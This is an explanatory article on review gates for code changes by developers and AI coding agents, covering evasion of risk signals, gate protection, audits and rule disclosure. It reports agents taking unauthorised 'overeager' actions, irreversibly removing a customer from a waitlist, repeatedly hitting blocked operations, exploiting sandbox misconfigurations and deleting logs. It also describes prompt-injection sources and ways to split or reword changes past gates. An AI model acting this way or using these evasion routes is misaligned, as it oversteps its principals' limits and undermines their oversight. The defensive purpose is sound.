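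Reviewers find it harder to approve a change without thinking when they must answer a specific question than when they only have to click "approve". Their written answers also record details that the platform's approval record leaves out. If the column turns out to have been needed, the team can look up whether the reviewer asked the couriers and got a wrong answer, or never asked. The team can then decide whether to change the question, the approver or the information attached to the flag.

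## How the signals can be avoided and made harder to avoid

Most published recall figures come from past changes whose authors faced no gate that held flagged changes for review. Once such a gate exists, unflagged changes move faster, so both people and agents produce more of them. A signal that predicted trouble well in the old data may then predict it less well.

### Attackers, deadlines and shortcuts

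An outside attacker avoids flags on purpose, so a team has to assume that the attacker has studied the review gate. The attacker may steal an account, corrupt a package or plant instructions in text that an agent reads. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) lists project documentation, instruction files, code comments and command output among the places where a coding agent can pick up such instructions.

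*Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) notes that companies judge engineers partly by the number and age of their open changes and by the lines they commit, so engineers will probably try to improve those numbers. One way is to split a large change so that each part stays under a size limit. But splitting is also good practice, and *Software Engineering at Google* (2017) describes review tools that encourage it by giving changes of more than 300 lines increasingly disparaging labels. A run of small changes is therefore not evidence that someone is avoiding review.

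An agent can avoid a flag without intending to deceive, when it meets an obstacle and finishes the task by a route that no rule covers. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) uses "overeager" for steps that make sense for the goal but the user never authorised, on harmless tasks that the agent could have completed within its limits. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), summarises roughly 7,500 test runs of this behaviour across four agent products. Claude Code's overeager rate was 0.0% when the prompt stated what the agent was authorised to do and 17.1% when it didn't. The researchers built the scenarios to test for this behaviour, so 17.1% isn't an everyday rate, but users rarely write down which actions are off-limits.

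Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), gives an example from outside programming. An AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, a removal it couldn't reverse. The agency calls this specification gaming, which means that the agent achieves the stated objective in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted.

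Agents can also be persistent. *Permission Denied* (2026) ran coding agents under a strict security policy and counted the operations it blocked. A third of the 2,051 trials had at least one blocked operation. Trials that hit the network restriction averaged 10.5 denials, compared with 1.4 for privilege restrictions. A few tasks account for much of the total, and the counts don't show whether an agent was repeating one request or trying different ones to get around the block. In either case, a gate could pause the session after several denials so a person can decide what the agent needs.

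An agent can avoid these signals without trying to conceal anything. When Claude models took offensive actions against real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic judged the actions misaligned but found that the models kept to their assigned exercises and never tried to hide evidence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also reports that models in internal evaluations used configuration mistakes in their sandboxes but did not compromise any outside system.

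Faster reviews reduce a developer's reason to avoid the gate, and a permitted route to the goal reduces an agent's need to find another. Neither would stop an attacker. One change usually isn't enough to determine which of the three is trying to avoid the gate, so its defences shouldn't depend on the author's motive.

### How each kind of signal fails

| Signal | How a harmful change can miss it | What makes that harder |
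|---|---|---|
| Size limit or risk score | It stays below the threshold | Adding up related changes |
| List of protected paths | It touches a file that nobody listed, or one that the team exempted | Holding changes to unclassified paths |
| Text pattern | It has the same effect in different words | Measuring the effect |
| Trusted author, bot or tool | Someone has compromised or altered the source | Tying trust to exact content and limiting access |

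Exemptions from review need particular care because they can let harmful code through. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA, 2025), an industry standard for protecting software from tampering, gives the example of a team that requires two reviewers for everything except documentation, which it recognises by file extension. Harmful code with that extension would avoid the two-reviewer requirement. SLSA recommends removing such exemptions. A team that finds this too much work could instead exempt only listed documentation folders whose contents no program runs and no agent reads as instructions.

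Names are just as unreliable. A runbook that edits tests but doesn't have "test" in its name would pass RADAR's check of runbook names, and only RADAR's later layers could stop it.

A source can also stay trusted after it changes. In one incident that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, a tool changed after a user had approved it. Harm followed in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval was tied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it was tied to a hash, a short code calculated from the tool's description and checked at every call. The compromised build component described earlier had the same weakness, because a familiar label came to point to different code.

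### Keep the gate out of the author's reach

A better formula won't help if the agent can alter the gate's inputs, settings or result. The gate should run on a system that the agent can't modify, take its rules from a protected location and calculate the diff itself. SLSA similarly has a trusted control system produce the records of how software was built, because an attacker who controls the build machine could make it report a false source.

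The rules need protection from administrators too. SLSA describes an administrator who turns off a repository's review requirement, pushes a change and turns the requirement back on. It recommends reviewing changes to the controls separately and moving the rules to the organisation level, where a repository's administrator can't edit them.

In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents from six agencies in five countries. The guidance, which the Australian Signals Directorate also publishes, says designers or operators must decide when an action needs human approval, and must not leave that to the agent. It also says agents shouldn't modify their own privileges or have write access to logs. Otherwise an agent trying to clear an error could remove the evidence a reviewer needs.

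The gate must also check exactly what will merge:

- **Later edits.** An approval should lapse when the author modifies the change.
- **Hidden steps.** If one commit adds something harmful and the next removes it, the overall diff shows neither, but the harmful version may stay in the project's history. SLSA's remedy is to merge the change as a single new commit or to review every commit.
- **Repeated submissions.** RADAR won't automatically approve a person's change that a reviewer has already rejected, according to Adams and colleagues. A gate should also recognise a close copy under a new number.
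- **Choice of reviewer.** Google let authors choose their own reviewers, and they could send simple changes to less thorough ones. That saves time on routine work, but for a flagged change the gate should choose.

### Measure the effect

A command that empties a table can be written in many ways, but a gate can detect the result by comparing a copy of the database before and after the migration, provided that the copy contains sample rows. Terraform's plan and a before-and-after comparison of permissions also show the effects of a change, however it is written.

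In ROGUE-AI's rebuilt incidents, checks that matched the text of an action were weaker than confirmation by the user or data-flow tracking, which follows where data came from and where an action would send it. The researchers also wrote variants designed to get around some of the defences. These are the totals for all five models:

| Defence | Harmful sessions, original version | Harmful sessions, adapted version |
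|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tool calls | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

Only 25 of the 62 defended replications had an adapted version, so part of each increase may reflect which incidents the researchers chose. The second row also mixes text checks with spending caps and limited credentials, which don't have the same weakness.

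The perfect result for confirmation calls for more caution because the simulated user approved only what the task had asked for, while real reviewers get tired and misunderstand requests. Confirmation also interfered with the work. GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with it, compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without any defence.

### Add up related changes

The small gate in the gift-card example flags any change that scores above 12%. Suppose an agent rewrites the shop's checkout, and the same work arrives either as one change or as ten:

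| | One change | Each of ten parts |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lines | 2,000 | 200 |
| Files | 40 | 4 |
| Score | 21% | 3.6% |
| Flagged | Yes | No |

Splitting the change into ten parts avoids the flag without reducing the risk. If each part's score of 3.6% is accurate and the parts fail independently, the chance that at least one is bad is 1 − 0.964¹⁰, or about 31%, which is higher than the score for the single change.

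The gate can score the parts together as well as separately. It could group all changes from the same task over two weeks, which would bring the score back to 21%. Since an author can open a new task to avoid this, the gate should also group changes that touch the same files or service. A longer period catches series that are more spread out but groups more unrelated work. Authors who split changes honestly needn't be penalized, because a reviewer can check how the parts fit together without treating the series as a violation.

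Permissions add up in the same way. One change may let a job read a secret, and a later one may let it contact a new host. Each may look reasonable alone, so the gate should compare current total access with the access in the last version a person approved, not just the previous version.

### Block unknown cases and limit credentials

Listing safe actions and flagging the rest is less risky than listing dangerous ones, because a missing entry causes a false alarm, which someone will notice and can correct, instead of letting a harmful action through. The joint guidance recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default.

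This can cause many interruptions, so it suits actions on live systems better than ordinary code edits. The list of safe cases also needs upkeep. According to the guidance, outdated lists can give agents more access than anyone intended, and a permission checked only at startup may no longer be valid when the agent uses it.

Some harmful actions will still get through, so a team also has to limit the damage they can do. *Authority Is Not a String* notes that an unrestricted command can read secrets, install packages, rewrite Git history and reach the network, all with the user's privileges. Suppose a mistaken deletion would cost $2 million on the live database and $500 on a test copy. If the agent's credentials work only on the copy, a deletion that gets through costs $500, however the agent words the command.

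The guidance describes a scenario in which a patching agent has broad write access. When someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, it installs the patch and deletes the logs. A filter would have to recognise the second request as harmful to stop the deletion, whereas an account without write access to the logs would prevent it however the request was judged.

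### What a random audit can catch

The random audits that help to calibrate a gate also make avoidance less reliable, because no wording or file size can guarantee that a change escapes a random draw. If a team audits a share *a* of unflagged changes, and *n* of them are bad, then

chance of inspecting at least one = 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ

With a 5% audit and 20 bad changes, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Inspection isn't detection, though. If reviewers catch half of the problems they look at, each bad change has only a 2.5% chance of discovery:

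| Unflagged bad changes | At least one inspected | At least one caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 12% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% |
| 59 | 95% | 78% |

To have a 95% chance of inspecting at least one of 20 bad changes, the team would have to audit about 14% of all changes at random. Audits are therefore good at exposing repeated bad changes, but they are poor at stopping a single attack and can't replace a hard rule on irreversible changes.

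The formula assumes a separate draw for each change. If the 20 changes are parts of one task, an auditor who sees only one part may find nothing wrong with it, so the auditor should be able to open the whole series. The system should make the draw after the change is final and keep the result if the author closes and resubmits the change. Otherwise, an author could keep resubmitting until the change wasn't selected for audit.

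Developers who know about the audits may take more care, but an agent that retains nothing between sessions won't, so for such an agent the benefit depends on how the team responds to the findings. When an audit finds a route that the signals don't flag, the team has to add a rule, remove the access or give the agent a permitted alternative.

### Secret or published rules

Meta's gate shows developers a change's risk score, the reasons for it and ways to reduce it, and lets them comment on whether the score was useful (Abreu et al.). This helps engineers correct mistakes and make real improvements, but someone in a hurry could also use it to lower the score without making the change safer.

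Keeping that number secret wouldn't work for long, because anyone who submits enough changes can learn roughly where the limit is. In the overeager tests, stating the authorised scope reduced Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions to zero, so hiding the limits from agents could also cause some of the behaviour that the gate is meant to catch.

A sounder approach follows Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key. For a gate, the closest equivalent to a key is the random selection of changes to audit. A team can publish its rules and the reasons for them, and keep only that selection secret. It can also check whether authors are sizing their changes to stay under a threshold. If a 400-line limit takes effect and changes of 350 to 400 lines become much more common while those of 400 to 450 nearly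 disappear, people are dividing their work to fit the limit.

### Which signals hold up under pressure

A signal is hard to avoid if avoiding it means giving up the harmful effect. Size is the easiest signal to avoid, because an author can split the same code into any number of smaller changes. It is still useful for sorting honest work, but reviewers shouldn't trust a change just because it is small. Text patterns are only slightly harder to avoid, since most effects can be coded in several ways.

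Signals based on file paths are harder to avoid for some files than for others. GitHub reads workflows only from a particular folder, so adding one requires a change to that folder. But a workflow may call a script stored elsewhere, and ordinary application code can be put almost anywhere.

Required permissions and effects on live state are the hardest signals to avoid. A program can't delete a live table without credentials that allow it, and the table is gone afterwards whatever the diff looked like. The gate has to check what access an action needs, not just whether a change adds access. It also has to monitor every route to the live system. *Overeager Coding Agents* has the same requirement for its own tests, because the verdict leaves out any action the observer misses.

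These stronger signals still miss some faulty changes. A wrong price calculation in the checkout needs no new permission and destroys no data when it merges, so a team must rely on tests, the risk score and random audits to find it.
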